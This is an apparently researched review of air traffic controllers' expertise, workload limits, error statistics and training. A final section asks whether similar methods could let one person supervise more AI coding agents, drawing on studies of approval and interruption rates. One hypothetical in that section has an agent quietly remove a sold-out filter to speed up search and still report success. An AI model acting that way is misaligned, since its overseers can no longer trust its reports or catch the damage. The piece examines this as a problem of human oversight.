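A plan to wait and look again works only if the controller still has attention to spare then. If experts use less effort on each aircraft, they should still have some attention left in traffic that fully occupies a trainee, and so reach saturation later. This is part of the usual account of controllers' expertise and is probably right, but direct tests seem rare.

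### Tests that answer half the question

A direct test would give experts and trainees the same traffic, add aircraft in steps, and record the point at which each person could no longer keep up. The Redding team's overload problem was close to this test, but the team gave it only to experts.

Other researchers have varied the traffic without comparing levels of experience. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* describes an experiment in China in which 41 licensed controllers, aged 26 to 34, handled simulated traffic of different densities while EEG sensors on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity. The team chose licensed controllers because most participants in earlier experiments had been students without practical experience. This made the results more realistic, but the experiment included no trainees for comparison.

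FAA tests described in *Continuous monitoring of brain dynamics with functional near infrared spectroscopy* also included only certified controllers. They worked realistic traffic at set levels of difficulty while sensors used infrared light to track blood oxygen in their brains. The results supported brain activity as a measure of workload, so testing trainees the same way could show whether the same traffic demands more from them.

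*Effect of Working Experience on Air Traffic Controller Eye Movement* compares qualified controllers with novices and reports that the qualified controllers searched the display more efficiently. Efficient searching should free some time, but a difference in eye movements does not show how many more aircraft a controller could handle.

A direct test would also need a good measure of how close each person is to the limit. Asking controllers how hard they are working may not be enough, because switching to easier methods can hide the strain. Researchers can instead add a simple second task, such as responding to a light, and measure how well controllers do it while they work. Controllers with more attention to spare should do better on the second task.

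Wickens and Dehais describe an experiment of this kind, published by Damos in 1978, in which flight instructors did better than student pilots on a second task while flying. Another study they cite found that heavier workload and stress disturbed experienced pilots' visual scanning less than other pilots'. These results resemble what the claim about controllers predicts. But much of a pilot's skill lies in handling the aircraft, and controllers have no equivalent minute-to-minute task.

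### An invented time budget

Experts could save enough time to handle more aircraft by doing practiced actions with less attention, grouping aircraft so there are fewer things to track, or deciding early which aircraft need little attention. A simple time budget with invented numbers shows how much early sorting could matter.

Suppose a trainee gives every aircraft 5 seconds of attention a minute, so twelve aircraft take the full 60 seconds. Suppose an expert instead gives 1 second to each aircraft that is not a factor and 7 seconds to each of the others.

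| | Trainee with 12 aircraft | Expert with 12 aircraft | Expert with 18 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a factor | 7 × 5 = 35 seconds | 7 × 1 = 7 seconds | 11 × 1 = 11 seconds |
| Need attention | 5 × 5 = 25 seconds | 5 × 7 = 35 seconds | 7 × 7 = 49 seconds |
| Total per minute | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | 60 seconds |

With 12 aircraft, the expert gives the five important ones 10 more seconds than the trainee does and still has 18 seconds left. The trainee spends more than half of each minute on aircraft that need almost no attention.

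Spare time matters because work arrives unevenly. Suppose a pilot reports a sick passenger and the controller needs an extra 30 seconds. The expert can make up the time in less than two minutes, but the trainee, who has no spare time, stays behind until an aircraft leaves the sector or someone helps.

The expert's advantage shrinks as more aircraft need attention. If a fraction *p* of the aircraft need it, the expert spends an average of 1 + 6*p* seconds on each one and can handle at most 60/(1 + 6*p*) aircraft. That is 20 aircraft if a third need attention, 15 if half do, and 12 if two-thirds do, which is no more than the trainee can handle. A line of storms could raise *p* by forcing aircraft off their usual routes, so that many that the expert had set aside need attention again.

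An expert handling 18 aircraft has no room for even one of them to stop being harmless, because that would raise the total from 60 seconds to 66. With 12 aircraft, three would have to change before the expert reached the limit. Sorting raises the number of aircraft an expert can handle, but an expert who uses all of that extra capacity is as exposed to surprises as a trainee with 12.

The other two ways of saving time would add to this. If practice cut the trainee's 5 seconds to 4, the trainee would reach the limit at 15 aircraft instead of 12. If three of the expert's five important aircraft were arrivals in a line, and watching them as a group took 12 seconds instead of 21, the expert's total for 12 aircraft would fall from 42 seconds to 33.

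The budget leaves out the time needed to sort the aircraft. It also assumes that one second is enough for each harmless aircraft and that the expert has judged correctly which ones are harmless, so a controller who wrongly dismisses an aircraft also appears to have plenty of time.

### What practice cannot make automatic

Practice saves attention on some parts of the job more than others. According to Wickens and Dehais, people can learn to do a task with almost no attention only if the same event always calls for the same response. Accepting a routine handoff on the keyboard probably comes close to this, but choosing which of two jets to move does not, because the answer depends on the surrounding aircraft, the weather and what each pilot is about to request. Wickens and Dehais conclude that many aviation decisions will always take attention, however expert the person making them.

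Experts may reach their limit because the number of real decisions keeps rising as traffic grows, even if routine actions still take little effort. The tactics experts use in overload help partly because they replace several decisions with one.

The limit depends on more than experience. Wickens and Dehais also describe a 1996 study of simulated traffic control in which the novices who performed better had stronger spatial working memory. Some trainees may therefore reach their limit later than others with the same training, and the best of them may handle more traffic than a weak expert, differences that a comparison of group averages would hide.

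### Experts in the overload problem

Most of the eight experts in the Redding team's study struggled at about 125 percent of a full workload, and one asked to stop, so experience had not removed the limit. With so few people in the study, the share of experts who would give up at that load could be anywhere from almost none to about half.

The test may have made these experts look worse than they would at work, because they did not know the airspace. In a real control room, a supervisor might also have split the sector before the traffic reached that level. But a controller in a simulator knows that no passengers are at risk, and may carry on longer than would be wise with real aircraft.

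When asked about signs of overload, the experts mainly named anxiety and communication errors. Colleagues may not notice the anxiety, but anyone listening to the frequency can hear a controller use the wrong call sign or ask a pilot to repeat a message. Such errors also make the overload worse, because a controller who instructs the wrong aircraft has to cancel the instruction, repeat it to the right one and listen to another readback when there is no time for extra calls.

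Controllers can delay reaching their limit by switching to simpler methods, as Sperandio found. But a controller who has no simpler method left may start making mistakes that create more work, and can then fall behind quickly even if no more aircraft arrive. An expert who recognizes the early signs can ask for help before that happens. Trainees might miss those signs or notice them too late.

### Most recorded errors came in ordinary traffic

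In FAA records from the late 1980s, about 33.9 percent of operational errors, in which controllers allowed aircraft to get too close, happened at average or low traffic complexity and only 19.2 percent at high complexity. If overload were the main cause of mistakes, we might expect most of them to happen in difficult traffic. But the records don't give the complexity for most of the remaining 47 percent. If three-quarters of that 47 percent had happened in difficult traffic, the order would be reversed.

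A more complete set of reports shows a similar ratio. In *An Examination of the Operational Error Database* (Rodgers, 1993), Schroeder and Nye analyzed 2,048 cases from en route centers between 1985 and 1988. These also included cases where an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without approval. A specialist at each center had rated the complexity of the traffic on a five-point scale. About 25 percent of the cases occurred when complexity was below average, 39 percent when it was average and 36 percent when it was above average.

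These percentages do not show that light traffic is more dangerous, because nobody knew how much time controllers spent at each traffic level. Suppose they spent 80 percent of their time in average or easier traffic and 20 percent in harder traffic. The harder traffic would then have produced 36 percent of the errors in 20 percent of the time, so an hour of it would have been more than twice as risky as an hour of average or easier traffic. The hourly risks would be equal only if controllers spent 36 percent of their time in harder traffic.

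The complexity ratings are also uncertain. Specialists called traffic "easy" with as many as 13 aircraft and "complex" with as few as 5. At the Denver center, 53 percent of cases were rated above average in complexity, compared with 21 percent at Miami. Schroeder and Nye could not tell how much of that difference came from the traffic and how much from how each center applied the scale.

The records are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes controllers make under load. Mistakes in computer entries or flight strips played a part in 16 percent of errors when controllers had unusually few aircraft compared with other errors at the same center, and in 37 percent when they had unusually many. Problems with the briefing at a change of controller rose from 2 to 10 percent, although the higher figure comes from only nine cases.

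This is a particular danger for controllers who rely on their strips instead of memory, as the retired controllers did for call signs, because a busy controller may put off updating the strips and leave them out of date.

Communication mistakes played a part in about 30 percent of cases at every level of traffic, yet the experts named such mistakes as a sign of overload. These findings could both be true, because communication mistakes could become more common in heavy traffic and still play a part in the same share of cases if other mistakes increased too. The records also leave out wrong call signs and missed readbacks that the controller corrected in time.

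### Errors with the information in view

Many errors involved misuse of available information rather than a shortage of it. In the same volume, Rodgers and Nye examined 1,053 errors from 1988 to 1991. Excluding the 15 most serious, which they analyzed separately, 47 percent involved inappropriate use of information on the radar display and 20 percent involved a pilot's readback. These groups overlap because some errors had several causes.

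Rodgers and Nye found that neither the number of aircraft nor the complexity of the traffic was significantly related to how close the aircraft came to each other, although they had expected more severe errors under heavier workload. The causes associated with more severe errors tended to suggest poor situation awareness. A controller handling eight aircraft who has stopped thinking about one of them may therefore let it get as close to another as a controller handling sixteen would.

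We would expect this failure if saving effort went wrong. An expert dismisses an aircraft as harmless, the aircraft begins to climb, and the expert doesn't look back in time. Controllers' poor memory for the assigned altitudes of climbing aircraft would make this more likely. But the reports don't record whether the controller had dismissed the aircraft, so we can't tell from them how many errors happened this way.

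Controllers often recover from errors. *Four Degrees of Separation* (Darby, 2012) describes an FAA study in which en route controllers were more likely to contain an error when it was more severe. Perhaps the more dangerous cases are easier to notice, or controllers put other work aside for them.

### Do experienced controllers make fewer errors?

In the late-1980s records, controllers with three to five years' experience made the most errors, perhaps because they were newly qualified and still learning to handle heavy traffic alone. Another possible reason is that there were many of them. The US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, and many of their replacements would have had about that much experience by the later 1980s.

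Later data can be adjusted for the size of each group. Broach and Schroeder (2005), in *Relationship of Air Traffic Control Specialist Age to En Route Operational Errors*, matched errors from fiscal years 1997 to 2003 with staffing records for non-supervisory controllers. They were studying age, but their counts can also be used to calculate errors per controller-year (one controller employed for one year) by length of service.

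| Years since joining the FAA | Controller-years | Errors | Errors per 100 controller-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3,697 | 48 | 1.3 |
| 4–9 | 7,765 | 498 | 6.4 |
| 10–14 | 16,038 | 1,132 | 7.1 |
| 15–19 | 14,944 | 1,009 | 6.8 |
| 20–24 | 5,682 | 345 | 6.1 |
| 25 or more | 3,773 | 199 | 5.3 |

The newest controllers have by far the lowest error rate, but this doesn't show that they are the safest. On-the-job training at an en route center took about three years on average, so most of this group were probably still trainees. They would have spent less time in charge of traffic, usually with an instructor who could step in. If they handled traffic for only a fifth as many hours as controllers in the next group, the two groups' hourly error rates would be about the same.

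After the first three years, the error rate changes much less. Controllers with at least 25 years' service had about a quarter fewer errors per year than those with 10 to 14. They may have been more skilled, but they may also have worked quieter sectors or spent fewer hours on position. Broach and Schroeder had no detailed measure of either. They point out that a controller in a busy, low sector where routes merge has more chances to make an error than one watching sparse traffic at high altitude.

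An earlier Center for Naval Analyses study for the FAA found a different pattern among 3,724 controllers. In data from 1991 to 1995, the share of controllers who had made an error fell sharply over the first few years at an en route center and then leveled off. The two studies may disagree because Broach and Schroeder counted years since joining the FAA, while the earlier study counted years at the center. Some of the "new" controllers in the earlier study could therefore have been qualified people who had moved from elsewhere.

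Comparisons between whole centers also provide some evidence that experience helps. Schroeder and Nye found that centers with a larger share of fully qualified controllers had fewer errors after adjusting for traffic volume and complexity (a partial correlation of −0.63). But the analysis covered only 21 centers, and those with many trainees may have differed in other ways, such as being short of staff or having to take experienced controllers away from traffic to teach.

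None of these records can show whether trainees saturate before experts. They include only errors made at the traffic levels controllers faced, and a supervisor who sees a trainee struggling will normally reduce the traffic or take over. A trainee may therefore saturate often without appearing in the error data.

The newer counts also end in 2003. When they began, controllers had to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet 2,000 feet apart vertically. Now 1,000 feet is usually enough up to 41,000 feet, so some of what counted as an error then would be normal separation today. An up-to-date comparison would need each controller's number of errors, hours on position, the traffic during those hours, and whether an instructor was present. It would also need many controllers, because 94 percent of the controller-years in Broach and Schroeder's data had no recorded error.

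## Can training teach these methods faster than experience does?

If experts handle more traffic because they sort and group aircraft, a course might teach those methods directly instead of leaving trainees to pick them up over several years. The Redding team thought so, and made four recommendations for the FAA's en route training based on its task analysis.

### What the Redding team advised

The team wanted instructors to organize lessons around traffic events. A lesson might begin with two jets converging at the same altitude, then introduce the separation rule, radio phrases and strip markings as trainees need them to handle the crossing. In a course arranged by topic, trainees learn each of these separately and have to work out later how they fit together.

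Trainees would also drill the cues that start each task, such as the signal that a neighboring sector is offering a handoff. Seamster, Redding and Kaempf (1997) explain in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis in Aviation* that a skill becomes automatic only after a great deal of practice, and only if trainees can easily recognize its cue.

The third recommendation was to teach scanning as part of a plan. For example, a trainee who has told a departure to stop climbing at 31,000 feet would learn to check it again when it should level off, and then check the jets above it. A trainee who scanned the whole display at an even pace would take longer and might miss the level-off.

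Finally, the team advised teaching controllers to judge their own workload. Seamster and colleagues class this self-monitoring as a strategy, which needs different training from an automated skill because no single cue triggers it. An instructor might ask trainees to rate their load every few minutes during an exercise, then compare the ratings with what they missed. A trainee who rated a period "comfortable" but forgot two handoffs would see the mismatch, which a score for the whole exercise would not show.

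The FAA based a new en route curriculum on the task analysis, but there seems to be no published study comparing its graduates with those of the older course. This gap matters because the team described what experts do but did not show that novices could learn to do it from instruction. Experts may group aircraft into events because they have already seen thousands of such events, and a lecture on grouping may not replace that experience.

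### Showing novices where experts look

Experts search a radar display more efficiently than novices, so showing novices the experts' eye movements might speed up learning. Kang and Landry tried this in *Using scanpaths as a learning method for a conflict detection task*. They recorded the scanpaths of 25 professional controllers in a simulator with realistic scripted traffic, then used the recordings to teach novices. They took the idea from other fields, where seeing an expert's scanpath had already improved novices' performance. The work was also part of Kang's dissertation, *Dynamic sequence analysis of a decision making task of multielement target tracking*, for which Kang first had to find a way to compare scanpaths over moving targets.

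The novices raised fewer false alarms after this training, which is encouraging, but they may have become better at telling conflicts from harmless pairs or just more reluctant to report a conflict. Suppose a novice detects 80 percent of conflicts and wrongly reports 30 percent of harmless pairs, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.4. If training halves the false alarms to 15 percent and the novice still detects 80 percent of conflicts, sensitivity has risen to about 1.9. If the false alarms fell to 15 percent only because the novice became more reluctant, sensitivity would still be about 1.4, and the novice would detect only about 63 percent of conflicts.

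Fewer false alarms may not make novices more like experts. Bisseret's experienced controllers raised false alarms on most harmless pairs of aircraft because they left a wide margin, whereas novices probably raise them because they can't yet tell which pairs are dangerous. Seeing where an expert looks might help novices spot dangerous pairs, but it doesn't teach them how much margin to leave.

The novices also had only one task, which was to detect conflicts. They did not have to talk to pilots, accept handoffs or remember unfinished climbs while they searched, and a scan that works well on its own may fail when other tasks interrupt it.

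### Practicing one part at a time

Working live traffic is a slow way to learn any particular skill. If a sector produces one difficult climb through another aircraft's altitude every hour, a trainee will see about six in a six-hour working day. An exercise that shows one every 30 seconds would present 120 in an hour. The psychologist Walter Schneider, who studied training for air traffic control in the 1980s, also proposed running simulated traffic faster than real time so that trainees could see the result of a turn in seconds instead of minutes.

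Whether this practice carries over to the full job depends on whether controllers do the parts at the same time or one after another. In a 2013 meta-analysis of many training experiments, Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues found that practicing parts separately was generally less effective than practicing the whole task when people normally had to do the parts simultaneously, but not when they did them in sequence.

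Much of a controller's work falls into the first group. A trainee can practice the steps of a handoff separately because they follow a fixed order. But searching for conflicts while listening to a pilot depends partly on dividing attention, which practicing each task separately would not teach. The meta-analysis found better results when people practiced the whole task and shifted their emphasis from one part to another. For instance, a controller could work one complete scenario while concentrating on the scan, then another while concentrating on radio calls.

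The Redding team's recommendations include drilling cues and teaching trainees to judge their overall workload. Part practice should work well for the cues, but it can't teach trainees to judge overall workload, because that workload comes from doing all the tasks together.

Seamster and colleagues add an argument about cost, citing a view from research on skill that the less designers know about a skill, the more realistic the simulator has to be. If designers know exactly which cue a trainee must recognize, a desktop program that shows it a thousand times may work as well as a full control-room simulator. The course can then save the simulator for practicing all the skills together.

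### Learning what to ignore

People also learn to ignore irrelevant information without being told to. In 1996 the psychologists Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch asked people to check strings such as "E [4] J K L", where the number is how many letters of the alphabet to skip. Any error in a string was in the first part, so the letters at the end did not need checking. With practice, people stopped checking those letters and got faster. Haider and Frensch called this information reduction.

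They then moved some of the errors to the end of the string, and participants missed many of them. The participants had saved effort by relying on a regularity in the task, and they kept relying on it after it stopped holding. A controller who has learned to ignore overflights at 37,000 feet could make the same mistake when one descends.

Lee and Anderson reported a similar process in 2001, using a simplified air traffic task. Players had to land planes on runways according to rules about wind, weather and type of aircraft. Lee and Anderson broke the players' improvement down to single keystrokes, then tracked their eyes, and showed that much of the improvement came from changes in attention. Players learned to look at the parts of the screen they needed for the next step and spend less time on the rest.

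That task had no converging aircraft to keep apart on a radar display, and its rules determined which information was irrelevant. In a real sector, which aircraft are irrelevant changes from minute to minute. An en route controller can always ignore the altitude of a runway, but may need an overflight's altitude five minutes after ignoring it. The experiment therefore shows how quickly selective attention can develop in a stable task, but a controller's work is only partly stable.

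Researchers have also tried to teach selective attention as a general skill. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and O'Hare (2007), who trained people to focus on the information most relevant to a task. The training did not use air traffic, but it helped participants with poor situation awareness when they later worked a simulated sector. The others may not have benefited because they had already learned what to look for on their own.

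The 2026 experiment tested whether questions alone could direct novices' attention. Fifty psychology students with no experience of air traffic control each worked two 16-minute scenarios with six aircraft in the sector. Every two minutes in the first scenario, a researcher imitated a phone call and asked three yes-or-no questions. Some students got questions about what was on the display, some about what it meant, some about what would happen next, and some about all three. A control group got no questions.

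The questions affected how students handled the first scenario, but most of the effects did not carry over to the second. Only the students who had answered questions about the future kept the strategy they had developed. This was an easy test of transfer, because the second scenario was the first one flipped and rotated, with new call signs, and it began after a five-minute break.

The students received no feedback on their answers, so they may have learned what a researcher thought important without learning whether they had judged it correctly. An instructor could provide that feedback by asking "Where will these two aircraft be in four minutes?" and then letting the trainee watch. Still, the result suggests that instructors who use questions should ask about the future. It also fits the Redding team's view that trainees should scan with a plan in mind.

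### What do decades of experience add?

Long experience might teach things that no course can. Researchers have looked for its effects by comparing younger and older controllers. Age normally slows people down, so if older controllers perform as well as younger ones, something must be compensating for the slowing.

Nunes and Kramer (2009), in *Experience-Based Mitigation of Age-Related Performance Declines*, studied Canadian controllers, who may work until 65. The younger controllers were 20 to 27 years old and the older ones 53 to 64. Both groups, and non-controllers of the same ages, took general cognitive tests and did simulated air traffic tasks of varying difficulty.

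According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks*, older controllers were slower than younger participants on simple tests of memory and decision making, much like older people who had never controlled traffic. But they did as well as younger controllers on simulated air traffic tasks, while older non-controllers did significantly worse than younger ones.

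Experience seems to have protected job performance more than the separate abilities behind it. In an earlier account, *Assessing the Degree to Which Domain Specific Experience Can Offset Age-Related Decline*, Nunes (2006) reported that experience reduced some age-related losses in those abilities, but only within narrow limits. It helped more on complex tasks, because a full traffic problem gives an experienced controller many more chances to use knowledge than a simple reaction test does. For example, the controller can choose a solution that needs no quick reactions.

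Comparing the controllers with the non-controllers gives an estimate of how much experience contributed. Suppose young non-controllers score 60 on a traffic task and older ones score 45, while young and older controllers both score 80. If age alone would also have lowered the older controllers' scores by 15 points, their extra decades of experience must have added about 15 points.

This estimate would be too high if the controllers who found the work hardest had already left. In AVweb's *Study Shows Older Controllers Can Do The Job*, a spokesman for the American controllers' union said that only 2 percent of those who had retired in the previous three years had reached the compulsory retirement age of 56. The union also pointed out that conditions and workloads in Canada differ from those in the United States.

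American evidence on older controllers is mixed. *Air Traffic Control Specialist Age and En Route Operational Errors* found that controllers aged 56 and over had the same odds of being involved in an operational error as younger ones, after accounting for exposure to traffic. But the retirement rule applies to controllers hired after May 1972, so most of those still working past 56 had probably joined before then and had unusually long careers. And when the FAA checked a selection test against working controllers' job performance in the late 1990s, older controllers scored lower on average on the performance measures, which included a computer test of technical skill and ratings by peers and supervisors.

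The Canadian result also gives some reason for hope about training. Controllers aged 20 to 27 matched colleagues who had decades of experience. A few years of training and practice, combined with a young person's speed, were enough to reach the same standard on these tasks. The two groups may still have worked differently. The younger controllers might have managed by thinking faster and the older ones by having less to think about, and scores alone would not show the difference.

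### How long does it take to qualify, and how many fail?

Estimates of the time needed to qualify in the United States vary by facility and source. In 2026, the FAA said a new recruit can take more than two years to certify, according to Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan*. AVweb, summarizing a report from the US Government Accountability Office (the government's auditors), says it can take up to six years. The National Academies estimate two to five years.

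Trainees spend only four to six months of this time at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City. That is at most a quarter of the total for a controller who qualifies in two years, and less than a tenth for one who takes six. Most of the rest is training at the facility, much of it with live traffic. A better Academy course could therefore shorten the whole process only if it let trainees progress faster in their own sector, where they still have to learn the local routes and wait for the situations they need to practice to occur.

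More than 30 percent of trainees at the Academy failed in fiscal year 2024, according to AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees*. That makes it hard to reach the National Academies' projection that 65 to 75 percent of recruits will certify. If 30 of every 100 recruits fail at the Academy, no more than five others can fail or leave later if 65 are to certify. The FAA's lower estimate, that closer to half will certify, allows for about 20 later losses. The comparison is rough because some recruits skip the Academy course and go straight to a facility.

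Losses on this scale also slow workforce growth. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* for 2025 to 2028 reports that the agency hired 1,811 controllers in fiscal year 2024 but lost 1,400, including those who failed training, for a net gain of 411. The combined number of certified controllers and previously certified controllers retraining elsewhere rose by only 108.

AVweb also reports the auditors' finding that only about 2 percent of applicants complete the whole process. This shows how strongly selection shapes the group researchers later call experts, but it isn't a training failure rate, since most applicants never start training.

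Some of the experts' apparent skill at ignoring distractions may come from that selection. Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues (2016), in *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies*, tested trainee controllers and a matched group of university students before and after the trainees' course. One test measured how much people slow down when they have to keep two tasks ready instead of one. The other was the Stroop test, in which people typically name the ink color of a printed word while ignoring the word.

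Both before and after the course, the trainees slowed down less on the first test, at least when they had plenty of time to prepare, and words distracted them less on the second. If Arbula and colleagues had tested everyone only at the end, the results would have looked like strong evidence that the course improves attention. But the tests measured general abilities, so the course may still have taught trainees which aircraft to ignore.

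Studying why trainees fail could also help show which methods are hardest to learn. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects data on each step of hiring and training but has not analyzed them to find out why people don't finish. GAO's own analysis suggested that aptitude test scores might be related to later success. If the FAA recorded whether trainees failed because they missed conflicts, fell behind with routine tasks or didn't ask for help in time, instructors would know whether to work on scanning, drill or judging workload.

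### Is it safe to teach shortcuts early?

An instructor might reasonably refuse to teach beginners the shortcuts that experts use. An expert who calls an aircraft "not a factor" has usually checked its altitude, its route and whether it is about to climb, perhaps without noticing each check. A trainee who copies only the conclusion will dismiss aircraft that the expert would have kept watching. Seamster and colleagues describe a standard principle of instruction that supports this caution: people learn complex skills efficiently only if they already have the simpler skills that the complex ones depend on.

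*On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that tested a display with novices, intermediates and experts. The display marked the combinations of speed and heading that would keep an aircraft clear of the surrounding traffic. All three groups did better with it. The experts worked out their own solutions and used the display to confirm them. The novices and intermediates relied on it more, and sometimes chose solutions with smaller safety margins than the experts would have considered.

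The display helped less experienced people reach an answer quickly but did not show them why an expert would reject some of those answers. Similarly, a lesson on dismissing aircraft could teach trainees to estimate as quickly as experts before they have learned to leave as large a margin.

Trainees can't rely on experience to correct such mistakes, because most of the mistakes do no visible harm. Suppose a trainee dismisses 60 aircraft a day and is wrong about one in a hundred, but nine out of ten wrong dismissals turn out well by luck. The trainee will see a dismissal go wrong only about once every 17 working days, and in that time about nine other wrong dismissals will have seemed correct.

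But this is also an argument for teaching shortcuts, since trainees will find some of their own whatever the course contains. Haider and Frensch's participants stopped checking letters although nobody had suggested it, and a trainee with fifteen aircraft has a much stronger reason to skip something. If instructors avoid the subject, trainees will choose what to ignore while they are busy, based on what has not yet caused trouble. An instructor sits with them during training on live traffic, but can't tell whether a trainee who leaves an aircraft unchecked has dismissed it or forgotten it, and different instructors may have different habits.

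The main danger is therefore teaching a shortcut without the conditions that make it safe, and teaching in the right order can prevent much of it. Trainees could first check every aircraft in full, in traffic light enough to allow it. They could then practice dismissing aircraft aloud, giving the reason and what would change their mind: "Level at 37,000, nothing else there, look again if he asks for lower." Van Paassen and colleagues recommend giving novices in experiments enough practice to handle common situations by recognition. The same practice would help trainees make these checks faster without skipping them.

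Some simulator exercises could then break the rule on purpose. While the trainee was dealing with something else, the pilot of one of the dismissed aircraft would ask to descend, or would climb past the assigned altitude. An instructor could stage ten such reversals in a morning, more than the trainee might see in half a year of live traffic at the rate in the example above. The instructor would have to vary the aircraft, the timing and the cause, or trainees would learn to watch only for a familiar pattern.

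## Could training and experience let one person supervise more AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Software developers now often run several at once, and a group supervised by one person is called an agent fleet. Supervising a fleet is like working a busy sector, because there is too much activity to follow closely, and the supervisor has to find the part that needs help when most of it doesn't. If controllers' methods suit this work, teaching those methods to supervisors might let each person handle more agents.

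### Ten coding agents and three decisions

Suppose a developer supervises ten agents working on an online shop, and three have stopped for a decision. One needs approval to delete an old column from the customer database. Another has changed how the shop calculates sales tax and needs approval to add the change to the shared code. The third needs the developer to choose between two wordings for an error message. Of the seven still working, one is writing tests for the tax calculation, one is building an invoice page that shows the tax, one is making the search faster, and four are fixing small bugs on separate pages.

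A developer who sorts the questions by consequence would give most attention to the deletion and the tax change. Deleted data may be impossible to recover and a wrong tax would overcharge customers, but anyone can reword a message later. The order of the answers matters less than it does with aircraft, because a stopped agent does no harm while it waits. The developer could answer the wording question first, in five seconds, and put that agent back to work.

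However, this sorts only the agents that have asked for something. The agent working on the search may have made it faster by removing the step that hides sold-out products, and it will report success. A controller faces a similar problem when an aircraft they have set aside begins to descend without calling.

Grouping related work would put the tax change, its tests and the invoice page together. If the first agent rounds the tax incorrectly, the tests may check for the same wrong rounding and the invoices will show it. The developer can decide on the rounding once and tell all three agents. But task descriptions don't show every connection. The search may rely on the column that another agent plans to delete, and neither description would mention it.

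The developer can also choose an action that needs little follow-up. For example, the developer could tell the agent to stop using the column but leave the data in place, rather than approve the deletion and watch for trouble all afternoon. If something breaks, the agent can go back to using the column within a minute, but somebody has to remember to delete it next month.

Finally, the developer can refuse new tasks until the tax change has been properly checked. Controllers have less freedom to do this, since they can ask a neighboring controller to hold aircraft but can't stop traffic from coming. A refused task may be urgent, though, or a colleague may start it with other agents that haven't been given the rounding decision.

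Checking will probably limit how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose each agent finishes a task every hour and a careful check takes 15 minutes. Ten agents would create 150 minutes of checking an hour, so one person could keep up with only four. If the developer spends 15 minutes on each of the three most important tasks and 2 minutes on each of the other seven, the total falls to 59 minutes, and one person can supervise all ten agents. As with the controllers' time budget, this works only if the developer chooses the right tasks to check carefully. The faulty search would probably get only a two-minute check, which might be too short to notice the sold-out products.

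### How experienced users supervise one agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some of the best direct evidence on experience. It analyzes usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent.

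Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long. Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This sounds much like what a controller does when they stop checking harmless aircraft and watch the rest.

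The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favorably, concluding that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Even experienced users left 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. The rates for new and experienced users are also hard to compare, because a new user who approves each step can reject one without interrupting the agent.

Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Selection probably matters too, because the heaviest users may have differed from the others from the start. The analysis covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five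 a day.

Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Either more skilled staff or better agents could explain these changes, and both may have improved in those months.

Habit is another possibility. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and suggests that this kind of review can become automatic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97, and would differ from a careless user only on the other three.

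To tell whether users had become more skilled or only more trusting, researchers would need to know whether the agent was going wrong each time a user interrupted it or left it alone. More skilled users should interrupt more of the bad turns without interrupting more of the good ones, while users who only trusted the agent more would interrupt fewer of both. Anthropic's figures show how often users interrupted the agent, but not how often the interruptions were justified.

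### Running several agents at once

A person can watch one agent work, but running several requires choosing which to watch. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents at once. Three simultaneous sessions was the most common number. The developers' maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one who described giving small, separate tasks to 20 agents.

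The developers had worked out methods similar to those of controllers. They planned which tasks could run together, kept agents from working on the same files, wrote notes about each session, arranged their screens to keep every agent visible, and decided which agent needed help first. The notes served the same purpose as flight strips. One developer without good notes "couldn't even remember" what they had told an agent.

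The developers had to be selective about what they read, because a coding agent produces text roughly six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, according to figures that Long and colleagues cite. If ten agents wrote continuously, one person could read less than 2 percent of the output. Yet the developers often missed the moments that mattered most, when an agent stopped with an error or a question, and discovered only later that it had been waiting.

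Long and colleagues then built a tool to support these methods and tested it with 16 other developers. Each developer worked on one project with the tool and one without it, for 20 minutes each. With the tool, the average number of agents running at the busiest moment rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of tasks completed rose from 4.19 to 5.69 out of six. The developers also thought they could comfortably supervise an average of 4.00 agents in future with the tool, compared with 2.56 without it.

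The developers also watched a five-minute video explaining the tool and the five practices behind it, so this study comes closer than the others to raising capacity by teaching a method. But the experiment can't separate the video's effect from the tool's, since the tool planned the work and flagged waiting agents for them. It also doesn't show that the developers supervised more agents well. The tasks left out code review, and neither the developers' sense of control nor their perceived success in redirecting the agents improved significantly.

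### More output without more checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a 28-month study of a software company, shows the difference between producing more and checking more. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

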